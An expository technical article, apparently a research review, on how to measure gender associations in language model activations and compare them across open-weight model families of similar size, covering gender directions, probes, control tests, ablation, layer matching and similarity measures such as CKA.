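# Gender associations in language model activations: how consistent they are across model families of similar size, and how to design the comparison

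## What is being compared, and what "consistent" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training, it picks up associations between gender and words whose definitions don't involve gender. For instance, it may give "she" a higher probability than "he" after a sentence about a nurse, and the reverse after one about an electrician. Researchers can measure these associations in the text a model produces, or look for them in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing that text. Meta, Alibaba, Google and other developers each build their own models, and an association found in one may not take the same form in another.

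Researchers often study one model, or a handful, and report the result as a finding about language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes this as a sampling problem. Each study examines particular "model instances", which differ in architecture, starting parameters and training data, and nobody has a representative sample of the models that could exist. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, similarly cautions that a behavioural result from GPT-4 does not automatically hold for LLaMA or Claude, since differences in architecture and training can produce systems that seem alike but work differently. A gender association in one Llama model is evidence about that model. Whether it is also good evidence about Qwen or Gemma has to be tested, and the answer depends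 on what "the same association" means.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to a token's vector twice. An attention block adds information from the tokens up to that point, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that vector alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

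An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Many papers call it a hidden state or a representation. Training sets the model's weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt, and the model uses them to compute activations from each text. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of five tokens yields 140 activations, or 430,080 numbers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which also follows the Llama design, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

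Researchers cannot directly compare activation vectors from two models. The vectors may differ in length, with 3,072 numbers in one model and 4,096 in the other. Even when the lengths match, the 17th number in one model need not represent the same thing as the 17th number in the other. Researchers therefore compute a score inside each model by the same procedure and compare the scores. The usual choice here is a latent gender score, which is the position of a word's or prompt's activation along a gender direction. This direction is a line through the model's activation space that researchers estimate from contrasts such as "she" and "he". Positive scores mean female-leaning. A model's scores for a fixed set of items, such as 50 occupations, make up its association profile.

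Researchers mostly take the score at the last token of the prompt. In these models, attention at each position covers only that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. In "My friend is a nurse", for example, the activation at "friend" cannot reflect the occupation, because "nurse" comes later.

### Which models allow the comparison

Outsiders can compute activations only if they can run the model themselves. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. With an open-weight model, the developer supplies the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to obtain the model's probabilities for any input.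 The paper concludes that closed models cannot support research on internal mechanisms, and that open weights support it only sometimes, because some questions also require the training data or code. Proprietary products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are closed, so only their developers can read the activations and other researchers have to work from output.

A family of open-weight models consists of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of a training recipe. Examples are Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), Mistral (Mistral AI) and OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI). Models within a family differ mainly in size, which developers state as a number of weights, so an "8B" model has about eight billion. Comparing models of similar size removes one difference between families, but others remain, including the training text, the tokenizer and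 the details of the architecture. A difference in gender score between Llama and Qwen could therefore have any of several causes.

Most releases also come in two versions. A base model has gone through only pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) describes this later stage as including training in dialogue and in doing what users intend while avoiding harmful or undesirable behaviour. Such training may well affect gender stereotypes, so a base model from one family is a poor match for an instruct model from another.

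### In the activations and in the output

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, separate the gender associations a model encodes from those it expresses, and measure both with the same prompts. For the prompt "My friend is a nurse", they compute a latent gender score from the activation at the last token. They also have the model continue the text many times, and a second model labels each continuation female, male or neutral from explicit markers such as pronouns. They measure output bias as the skew towards female or male in those continuations, or in the probabilities the model gives to words such as "she" and "he".

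The two measurements can disagree. A developer might train a model to write "they" about anyone whose gender the prompt leaves open, and the activation for "nurse" could still lie well toward the female end. Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes what a system represents from what its later computations use. In its example from neuroscience, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Studies of language models often rely on a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model makes causal use of it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. In *It's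 How You Ask*, a probe identified whether a prompt ended with a woman's or a man's name with up to 72% accuracy, yet the name had no effect on the model's answers.

### Knowledge of gender, and stereotype

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from stereotypical gender, which is only associated with the word. "Mother" is female by definition, whereas "nurse" is not, though many people and much of the text that models train on treat it as female. Veloso and Schütze build matching test sentences for each kind. The continuation "she" follows from the meaning of the noun in "The sister is nice, isn't", but rests on a stereotype in "The nurse is nice, isn't". First names are harder to classify. Veloso and Schütze count them as factual, as is usual in the field, but acknowledge that gender guessed from a name can be wrong.

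A good model needs factual gender associations. *DiFair* (2023), an earlier benchmark, sets the standard that a model should favour neither gender where a sentence specifies none and the correct one where it does. Inside a model, however, factual and stereotyped associations are hard to separate. Veloso and Schütze switched off 50 neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct factual answer also fell, from 91% to 80%. The same difficulty affects the latent gender score, because researchers usually estimate the gender direction from words that are gendered by definition. A high score for "nurse" means that its activation lies toward the same side as "woman" and "she", but it does not show that the model stores stereotypes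 separately from factual gender.

A score also doesn't show whether the association does harm. Many papers leave the link to harm implicit. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 never defined "bias". "Association" is the narrower term, and it covers a lean that matches the actual share of women in an occupation as well as one that exaggerates it.

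This literature also treats gender narrowly. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, call the concept contested and multifaceted, covering how people see themselves, how others see them and what society expects of them, but for measurement they assume that a single feminine-to-masculine dimension may capture it inside a model. Of the 151 papers on gender in Ghosh and Wilson's review, 138 used only two genders, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation. Most of the work on activations is also in English, where a prompt such as "My friend is a nurse" doesn't specify the friend's gender. In French or Spanish, the words for "friend" and "nurse" may reveal it. Agreement between models in English may not extend to other languages. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), output scores varied more from model to model in Persian.

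### Six claims about consistency

Trott faced a similar ambiguity in asking whether two models contain "the same" mechanism, and listed five ways in which mechanisms might correspond, including their function, their position in the network and when they appear in training. Two mechanisms can match in some of these ways but not others. In Trott's test case, attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same point in training in small models that differed in size and training seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices), but often in different layers. For gender associations, "consistent across families" can mean any of six things.

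- A gender signal exists in each model. Occupations spread out along the gender direction more than they do along directions that researchers pick at random. Two models can both pass this test and disagree about every occupation.
- An item leans the same way. "Nurse" falls on the female side in both models. This claim needs a stated zero point, because, as Cyberey and colleagues point out, the origin of a model's activation space may not be where neutral inputs lie. Moving the zero can change the lean of any item near the middle.
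- Items fall in the same order. If "nurse" scores above "librarian" in one model, it does so in the other. The usual summary is profile agreement, the correlation between two models' association profiles over the same items. A rank correlation uses the order alone, and an ordinary correlation also takes account of the spacing.
- The signal follows the same course over the layers. Models differ in depth, so researchers divide a layer's number by the total to get its relative depth: layer 14 of 28 and layer 16 of 32 both lie at 0.5. Two models agree in this sense if the signal rises and fades at similar relative depths.
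- The signal has the same strength. The gap between "nurse" and "electrician" is equally wide in both models, once researchers have allowed for the typical length of each model's activation vectors. Output can show the same stereotypes at different magnitudes, as *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports, and nothing prevents activations from doing so.
- The signal has the same causal effect on output. Researchers change the activations along the gender direction and measure how far the output moves. Bouchouchi and colleagues remove that component altogether, while Cyberey and colleagues scale it up or down. One model may rely heavily on the signal when it chooses a pronoun, and another with an identical profile may hardly use it.

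All the other claims require that a signal exists. Apart from that, the same data can support one claim without bearing on another, or even while counting against it. The following scores for two invented models and four occupations illustrate this.

| Occupation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| Librarian | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Programmer | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Electrician | −4.0 | −2.5 |
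| Average of the four | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Gap between nurse and electrician | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Both models rank the occupations in the same order, and profile agreement is a perfect 1.0 because each of Model B's scores equals a quarter of Model A's score minus 1.5. But "nurse" and "librarian" lean female in Model A and male in Model B, and Model B's gap is only a quarter as wide. The average row gives each model's default lean, and Model B's is male. Bouchouchi and colleagues allow for such a default in model output, where writing masculine forms by default would shift every occupation's score even if the model treated all occupations alike. Subtracting Model B's average changes its scores to +1.0, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.0. All four leans then match Model A's in direction and differ only in strength. That difference could also be due to scale, since the gaps are equal relative to vector length if Model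 A's vectors are typically four times as long as Model B's.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose that in a variant of Model A, "nurse" and "librarian" trade scores, as do "programmer" and "electrician". Every occupation keeps its lean, and the four scores still run from +4.0 to −4.0, but the order changes, and the variant's profile agreement with the original is 0.80. Adding "mother" at +10 and "father" at −10 to both lists raises agreement to 0.97, only because both models encode what those two words mean.

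## How a gender association is read from activations

To compute a latent gender score, researchers choose the items, place them in prompts that don't specify gender, run the model, and save the activation at one token and one layer. They estimate a gender direction from separate text that mentions gender, then compute how far the saved activation lies along it. Almost every step can be done in more than one accepted way, so two papers' scores for "nurse" may measure somewhat different things.

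### From items to activations

Bouchouchi and colleagues use 14 professions and 16 sports as items. They combine each item with six neutral ways of referring to a person, such as "My friend", "Someone I know" and "An individual". "Nurse" appears in six prompts, and its score is the average across them. Scores can change with the wording, so averaging reduces the effect of any one phrase.

Some researchers save the activation at the last token. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, study first names and save the activation at the name itself, averaging over its tokens if the tokenizer splits it. *It's How You Ask* averages over every token in the prompt, as do Hai and Li (2026) in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a study of classifiers used to detect social bias in activations. Averaging over a long prompt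 dilutes each word's contribution.

The direction has to come from the same layer as the activation, so researchers either repeat the calculation at every layer or choose one layer. Cyberey and colleagues choose it on a separate set of prompts, by checking whether the sign of the score matches the gender the model favours in its output. They exclude the 5% of layers nearest the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected layer 25 or 26 of 32, depending on how they estimated the direction. Hai and Li scanned every layer of two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT, and often found that the first or second layer worked best. The results are compatible because Hai and Li were looking for explicit words such as "man" and "woman", which are easy to recover near the input, while Cyberey and colleagues were looking for the gender that the model was about to output.

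### The mean difference

The idea of a gender direction predates today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec, which stores one fixed vector of 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction that roughly represents how the two words differ. When they ranked occupations along this direction, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most extreme at the female end, and "maestro" and "skipper" at the male end.

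"She" and "he" differ in more than gender, for instance in how often people write them, so one pair gives an unreliable direction. The simplest remedy is to average over several pairs. If fᵢ is the activation for the female word in pair i, mᵢ is the activation for the male word, and there are N pairs, the mean difference is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − mᵢ)

Researchers usually divide v by its own length, so that only its direction matters. The latent gender score of an item with activation h is then the dot product

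s = h · v

which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers each, with "she" minus "he" equal to (2, 1) and "woman" minus "man" equal to (2, −1). Averaging these differences gives (2, 0), cancelling the second numbers, on which the pairs disagree. Dividing the average by its length gives the direction (1, 0). If the activation for "nurse" is (3, 4) and the one for "electrician" is (1, 2), their scores along this direction are 3 and 1. The origin of the activation space, which scores zero, need not be gender-neutral, so two positive scores don't establish that both occupations are associated with women. Subtracting the mean score of 2 centres the scores, giving +1 for "nurse" and −1 for "electrician".

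Centring scores on the items' mean makes the zero point depend on which items are in the list. Adding "secretary" with a score of 5 would raise the mean to 3 and move "nurse" to zero. Cyberey and colleagues instead subtract the average activation of prompts for which the model favours neither gender, so zero represents the average of those prompts, whatever items are in the list. Neither method changes the order of the items.

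Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding the mean difference to the activations on one side of the pairs brings them closer to their partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. But the mean difference includes everything in which the two sides differ on average. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), the mean differences for six separate concepts pointed in much the same direction, because the prompts on one side all contained a modification and the activations reflected it. One shared component accounted for at least 68% of the variance in every model. For gender, making the two sides identical apart from the gendered word guards against such unrelated differences. An and colleagues take 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each gendered word and swap in its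 counterpart, so that "she" and "he" each appear in the same 6,000 contexts.

Cyberey and colleagues also propose a weighted version of the mean difference, which uses the model's output to sort prompts into female, male and neutral, and gives more weight to prompts with a stronger lean. In most of their eight models, the resulting scores follow output more closely than those from the plain mean difference. This is partly expected, because output helped define the direction. Comparing activations with output requires a direction estimated independently of output.

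### The first principal component

Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. An and colleagues adapt it to activations. They first average each gendered word's activation over its contexts, since a language model, unlike word2vec, computes a different vector for a word each time it appears. For each of nine word pairs they find the midpoint, cⱼ = (fⱼ + mⱼ)/2, and subtract it from both words. The gender direction is the first principal component, written PC₁, of the 18 resulting vectors:

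v = PC₁ { fⱼ − cⱼ, mⱼ − cⱼ : j = 1, …, 9 }

In the invented model, subtracting each pair's midpoint leaves (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) for the first pair and (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) for the second. These four points vary most in the first number, so the direction is again (1, 0).

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a similar-sounding procedure that gives a very different answer. The procedure takes the pair differences, subtracts their mean, and then finds the first principal component. In the example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the direction is (0, 1). Subtracting the mean has removed what the pairs share and left only how they differ from each other. "Nurse" still gets a higher score than "electrician", 4 against 2, but the score has nothing to do with gender. Im and Li describe the general problem. If every pair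 differs by the same vector, the differences have no variance and the component doesn't exist. In their tests on a Llama chat model, steering with the mean difference beat steering with this kind of component on all seven behaviours. Steering is a different task from measurement, but a paper that reports "PCA on pair differences" should state which vectors it centred.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same line, and software may return either. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering models, compares the average scores of the two sides and reverses the direction if they are in the wrong order. The mean difference doesn't need this step, but skipping it for principal components could turn perfect profile agreement between families from +1 into −1.

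An and colleagues test whether one component is enough to capture gender. They train a simple classifier to predict whether each of 470 first names belongs mostly to women or to men, once from the full activation and once from only the score along the first component. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 75.5% with the full activation and 75.2% with the single score, compared with 47.1% with the score along a random direction. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 74.0% with the full activation and 67.8% with the single score. The same method can capture gender less completely in one model than in another, so a lower score in that model may result from the direction used rather than from a weaker gender association.

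### The trained probe

A linear probe learns its direction from activations that carry a label, such as 1 for female and 0 for male. In its usual form, logistic regression, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the female examples and low for the male ones. The vector w then serves as the direction, and w · h as the score. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, uses both methods on the same prompt pairs: the mean difference to change the model's behaviour, and the probe to test how well activations separate the two conditions.

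The two directions can differ because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the mean difference uses only the centres of the two groups, while a probe uses every example. When the groups form equally shaped, bell-shaped clouds, Hai and Li give the best direction as

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_f − μ_m)

where μ_f and μ_m are the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a great deal for other reasons. Suppose that, in the invented model, both numbers have a variance of 1 within each gender and tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.5. The best probe direction is then proportional to (2, −1) instead of (1, 0). A "librarian" at (2, 0) scores below "nurse" on the mean difference, 2 against 3, but above it on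 the probe, 1.8 against 0.9. Two studies of one model could thus rank the occupations differently without either having made a mistake.

### The nearest-neighbour score

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, measure gender association without estimating a direction. They study models that accept both images and text and represent an image as a series of visual tokens, each covering a small patch. Their Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) compares each visual token with a reference list of gendered words, half female ("woman", "mother", "wife") and half male.

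The method first projects the token's activation into the space in which the model represents text. It then finds the k reference words whose vectors point in the most similar direction, with k usually set to 20. Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1, and the score is their average:

LALS = (1/k) Σᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the +1 or −1 of the i-th neighbour. If 14 of the 20 neighbours are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4. For a whole image, Marin-Llobet and colleagues average the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

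LALS requires no training and no image labels. Its scores range from −1 to +1 in every model, which seems convenient for comparisons. Because it only counts neighbours, it discards information about how close they are. The score also depends on the projection into text space. Marin-Llobet and colleagues haven't tested how much the choice of projection matters, and they note that such projections are less reliable in early layers. A trained probe's estimates for the same ambiguous images correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two readouts overlap but aren't interchangeable. These results come from images shown to four vision-language models, and text prompts may produce a different pattern.

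### Checking that the score reflects gender

Items will spread out to some extent along any direction, so a spread along the gender direction is not yet evidence of anything. Bouchouchi and colleagues summarise the spread in a latent polarisation score:

S = (standard deviation of the item scores) / (mean length of the activations)

Dividing by the length adjusts for the longer vectors that later layers tend to have. S is computed at each layer for a whole category of items, such as professions, and then for each of 200 random directions. The middle 95% of the random-direction results form a reference range, and a gender score above that range counts as a signal.

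The invented model would fail the test. The scores of 3 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1, and the activations have lengths of 5 and about 2.2, so S is about 0.28. But the activations for the two occupations differ by (2, 2), so they are furthest apart along the diagonal, and half of all possible directions separate them at least as widely as the gender direction does. The difference between "nurse" and "electrician" in this model would therefore not be especially about gender.

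Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, however. Real activations vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, so a gender direction that happened to capture some of this variation could score higher than most random ones. Bouchouchi and colleagues therefore also score months, languages, diseases and colours, which they expect to have little or no association with gender. If the gender direction merely captured general variation, diseases should spread out along it too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, professions and sports spread out much more than these four categories, whose scores were comparable to those for random directions.

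As a further check, Marin-Llobet and colleagues shuffled the female and male labels in their reference list and recomputed LALS. This removed 98% of the signal, so the score must depend on which words are female and which are male, rather than on some general property of the space. Ten images without people had an average score of +0.001. Varying the number of neighbours from 10 to 50 changed the measured gap between genders by less than 15%.

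Probes require stricter checks, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise its training examples. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well as it did on the real labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of what the model encodes. A probe can also succeed by picking up simple features of the prompts. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe predicted with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. A classifier given only the types of instruction, without the activations, reached 80%. The paper therefore uses 80% as the probe's baseline, rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

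### When a probe misses a signal

Control tasks guard against false positives. Hai and Li address false negatives, where a probe finds little even though the signal exists. They tested six open-weight models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) for information about gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "man" and "woman". They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

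On the pairs, every model reached an AUC of 1.000 for every attribute. Hai and Li then built sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a marker and the rest were neutral with random labels. On these sets, the same models reached an AUC of only 0.67 to 0.73.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the fall. If the probe draws one sentence from each group, the chance that at least one has a marker is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and a strong marker is enough to put the two in the right order. In the other 49% of draws the probe can only guess, and it is right half the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.245, or about 0.755. In general, if α is the share of sentences with a marker and s is the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them, the maximum is

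AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the theory's assumptions no classifier can do better, however complex. The measured values fell somewhat below the limit because the probes had only 300 sentences to learn from.

Once s exceeds about 4, the AUC on matched pairs is practically 1 and can't distinguish between models. For gender, s was 18.7 in GPT-2 XL and 8.3 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet both had a perfect AUC. A result near chance, on the other hand, may only mean that the test was too small. With 300 sentences, at least 5 or 6% must have a marker before the test can detect even a strong signal, and halving that share quadruples the number of sentences required. When too few sentences have a marker, Hai and Li recommend reporting that the test was underpowered rather than that the model is unbiased.

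The theory also covers activations that lie on a curved surface. A linear probe then measures the straight-line distance between two groups instead of the distance along the surface, which limits how far apart they can appear. Hai and Li confirm this on artificial spheres but treat it only as a qualitative factor in real models. More flexible probes did not generally improve results. Across 72 settings, a small neural network had a median AUC 0.015 below that of the linear probe.

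The most relevant result for occupations comes from applying the probe trained on markers such as "man" and "woman" to sentences about 16 occupations that mentioned no gender. It separated occupations that employ mostly women from those that employ mostly men with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Because the probe was trained only on explicit markers, this is good evidence that the direction for explicit gender also carries stereotypes. A second probe, trained directly on the neutral sentences, reached 1.000 in every model, but this is less convincing because the same occupation could appear in both the training and test data in different sentence frames. The probe may have learned to identify individual occupations instead of a gender association. A control task with arbitrary labels for the 16 occupations would test this.

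### Whether the model uses the signal

*It's How You Ask* provides limited evidence that a model can encode the gender of a name without using it in its answers. A probe predicted the gender of a sign-off name that had no effect on the answers, but its accuracy peaked at only 0.717, at layer 5 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At the same layer, another probe reached an accuracy of 0.988 in predicting whether the request used wording more typical of women or of men, and the wording did affect the answers. The accuracy for names may be lower partly because the activations were averaged over all tokens, and the name is a small part of the prompt. The probe results and the answers may also come from different models, because the paper attributes its output results to GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, and it names no other model for the sign-off test.

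A probe can find gender information that doesn't affect the model's output. It is trained to combine the numbers in an activation in whatever way best predicts gender, but the model's later layers have fixed weights, which may respond to other directions. To test whether those layers respond to the gender direction, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and run the rest of the model.

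Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the gender direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the gender direction in the invented model changes "nurse" from (3, 4) to (0, 4) and "electrician" from (1, 2) to (0, 2). Both then score zero, and nothing else changes. Bouchouchi and colleagues do this at every layer and token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the polarisation of professions in the generated text from 0.44 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's choice of gender evidently depended on this direction, or on something closely tied to it.

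Ablation requires a control too, because any change to the activations might disturb the output. Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction at one layer of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and asked the model to guess the gender of people in ambiguous images. The share of nurses it called female fell from 65% to 30%, while the share for firefighters stayed at 0%. In another test, adding a female direction changed "male" answers to "female", but adding a random vector of the same length did not. The remaining 30% shows a limit of ablation, since information about gender may lie along several directions and in several layers. Even an ablation with no effect therefore wouldn't prove that the model ignores gender.

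Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed for a matching prompt. For example, researchers can run "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse", copy the activation at one layer from the second run into the first, and see whether the next words change. The inserted vector is one the model actually produces, which ablation doesn't guarantee. *It's How You Ask* patches one layer at a time on 1,034 pairs of prompts, one in women's typical wording and one in men's, and measures how far the next-token probabilities shift. The shift was largest in layers 0 to 7 and smaller in later layers. This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it can't show that the output became more like the response to the other prompt. Patching a full activation also transfers everything that differs between the two prompts. To test the gender direction itself, researchers would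 have to swap only the component along that direction and check whether "she" becomes less likely and "he" more likely.

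## How scores from different models are put on a common footing

Latent gender scores from two model families aren't directly comparable, because each score is a distance in its own model's activation space. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compares five instruct models with 7 to 14 billion weights, of which only Llama and Mistral match in both width and number of layers.

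| Model | Numbers per activation | Layers | Layer at relative depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 32 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3,584 | 28 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4,096 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 5,120 | 40 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3,584 | 42 | 21 |

The axes are arbitrary too, because rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to match would change every number in every activation but leave the output the same. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) shows the effect of this on probes for empathy in three models. The probes were almost perfect within their own model, with an AUC of at least 0.996, but agreement across models was close to zero, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.18.

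Vector lengths, tokenizers and the sign of a principal component can differ as well. The three main ways to deal with these differences are to compare only the scores, to compare how a whole set of items is arranged, and to map one model's space into the other's. Each requires stronger assumptions than the one before.

### Comparing association profiles

Comparing profiles requires only that researchers can estimate a gender direction in each model. They score the same n items in both models, rank them, and compute Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

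ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. If two models rank five occupations identically except that two neighbours trade places at each end of the list, the sum is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Differences in vector length and zero point drop out, but researchers have to fix the sign first, for instance by checking that "mother" scores above "father" in every model.

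Tokenizers are a problem when the activation comes from the item itself, because "electrician" may be one token in one family and three in another. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) averages over a word's tokens. Another solution is to end every prompt with the same full stop and take the activation there. This is harder with instruct models, because each family has its own chat template. Kim and Han apply these templates and read the final token, which belongs to the template and differs between families.

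Researchers must also decide which layers to compare. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, provide the best evidence for matching layers by relative depth. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models and, at each layer, identified each text's ten nearest neighbours by activation. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more of these neighbours than other layers did. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, whereas layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

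Matching layers by relative depth is only approximate. Layer 10 of 32 lies at a relative depth of 0.31, and layer 20 of 42 at 0.48. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. Relative depth should therefore work better for models of similar size. The similarity between layers also depends on the type of text. On web text, the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at all depths, but on prompts that gave instructions, the activations in their later layers were not similar.

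Researchers can choose a grid of relative depths, take the nearest layer in each model, and report profile agreement at every depth. At a depth of 0.3, they would compare layer 8 of 28 in Qwen with layer 10 of 32 in Llama. Searching for the pair of layers that agrees best is less sound, because these two models have 896 possible pairs and the best result will look good partly by luck.

Researchers can also compare strength by dividing each model's polarisation score (the spread of its items relative to vector length) by the typical score along random directions in the same model. This ratio still depends somewhat on the model's width, d, which is the number of values in each activation vector. If a share p of the total variance among the items lies along the gender direction, the ratio to the root-mean-square random score is √(dp), because a random direction captures an average share of 1/d.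 With p at 1% in all three models, the ratio is 6.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in Phi-4. Reporting p as well helps readers avoid mistaking these different ratios for a difference in gender association.

### Comparing the geometry of whole item sets

A profile describes the items along only one direction. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses the distances between items. With 50 occupations, researchers compute the distance for each of the 1,225 pairs within each model, then correlate the two models' lists of distances. They don't need to match up the models' axes or even estimate a gender direction.

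Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is similar but uses dot products. Let X be the table of activations for n items in one model. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of items, and L is the same matrix for the other model. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the formulas as

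HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where H subtracts the mean and tr adds up the diagonal. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either space, or multiplying all its activations by a constant, leaves it unchanged. Since K and L are both n by n, the models can have different widths.

The measure fails badly with few items and wide activations, which is the usual situation for a list of occupations. For two tables of unrelated random numbers with the same width P, a formula that Murphy and colleagues quote reduces to

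chance CKA ≈ P / (P + n + 1)

With 50 items and a width of 4,096, two models with nothing in common would score about 0.99, and with 2,048 items they would still score 0.67. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the only large entries in K and L are on the diagonal, where each item is paired with itself. This makes K and L similar even when the models are unrelated. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance level is lower than the formula gives, but it can still be far from zero.

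One remedy is to set the diagonals to zero and correct for what that removes. Hu and colleagues use this estimate, where K̃ and L̃ are the matrices without their diagonals and **1** is a column of ones:

HSIC₀ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Putting it into the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which is about zero for unrelated data and can be negative. The correction changed the result in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), where adding random noise to language model activations raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that some bias remains when researchers record only a sample of a network's units. This should matter less for open-weight models, where researchers can record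 every unit.

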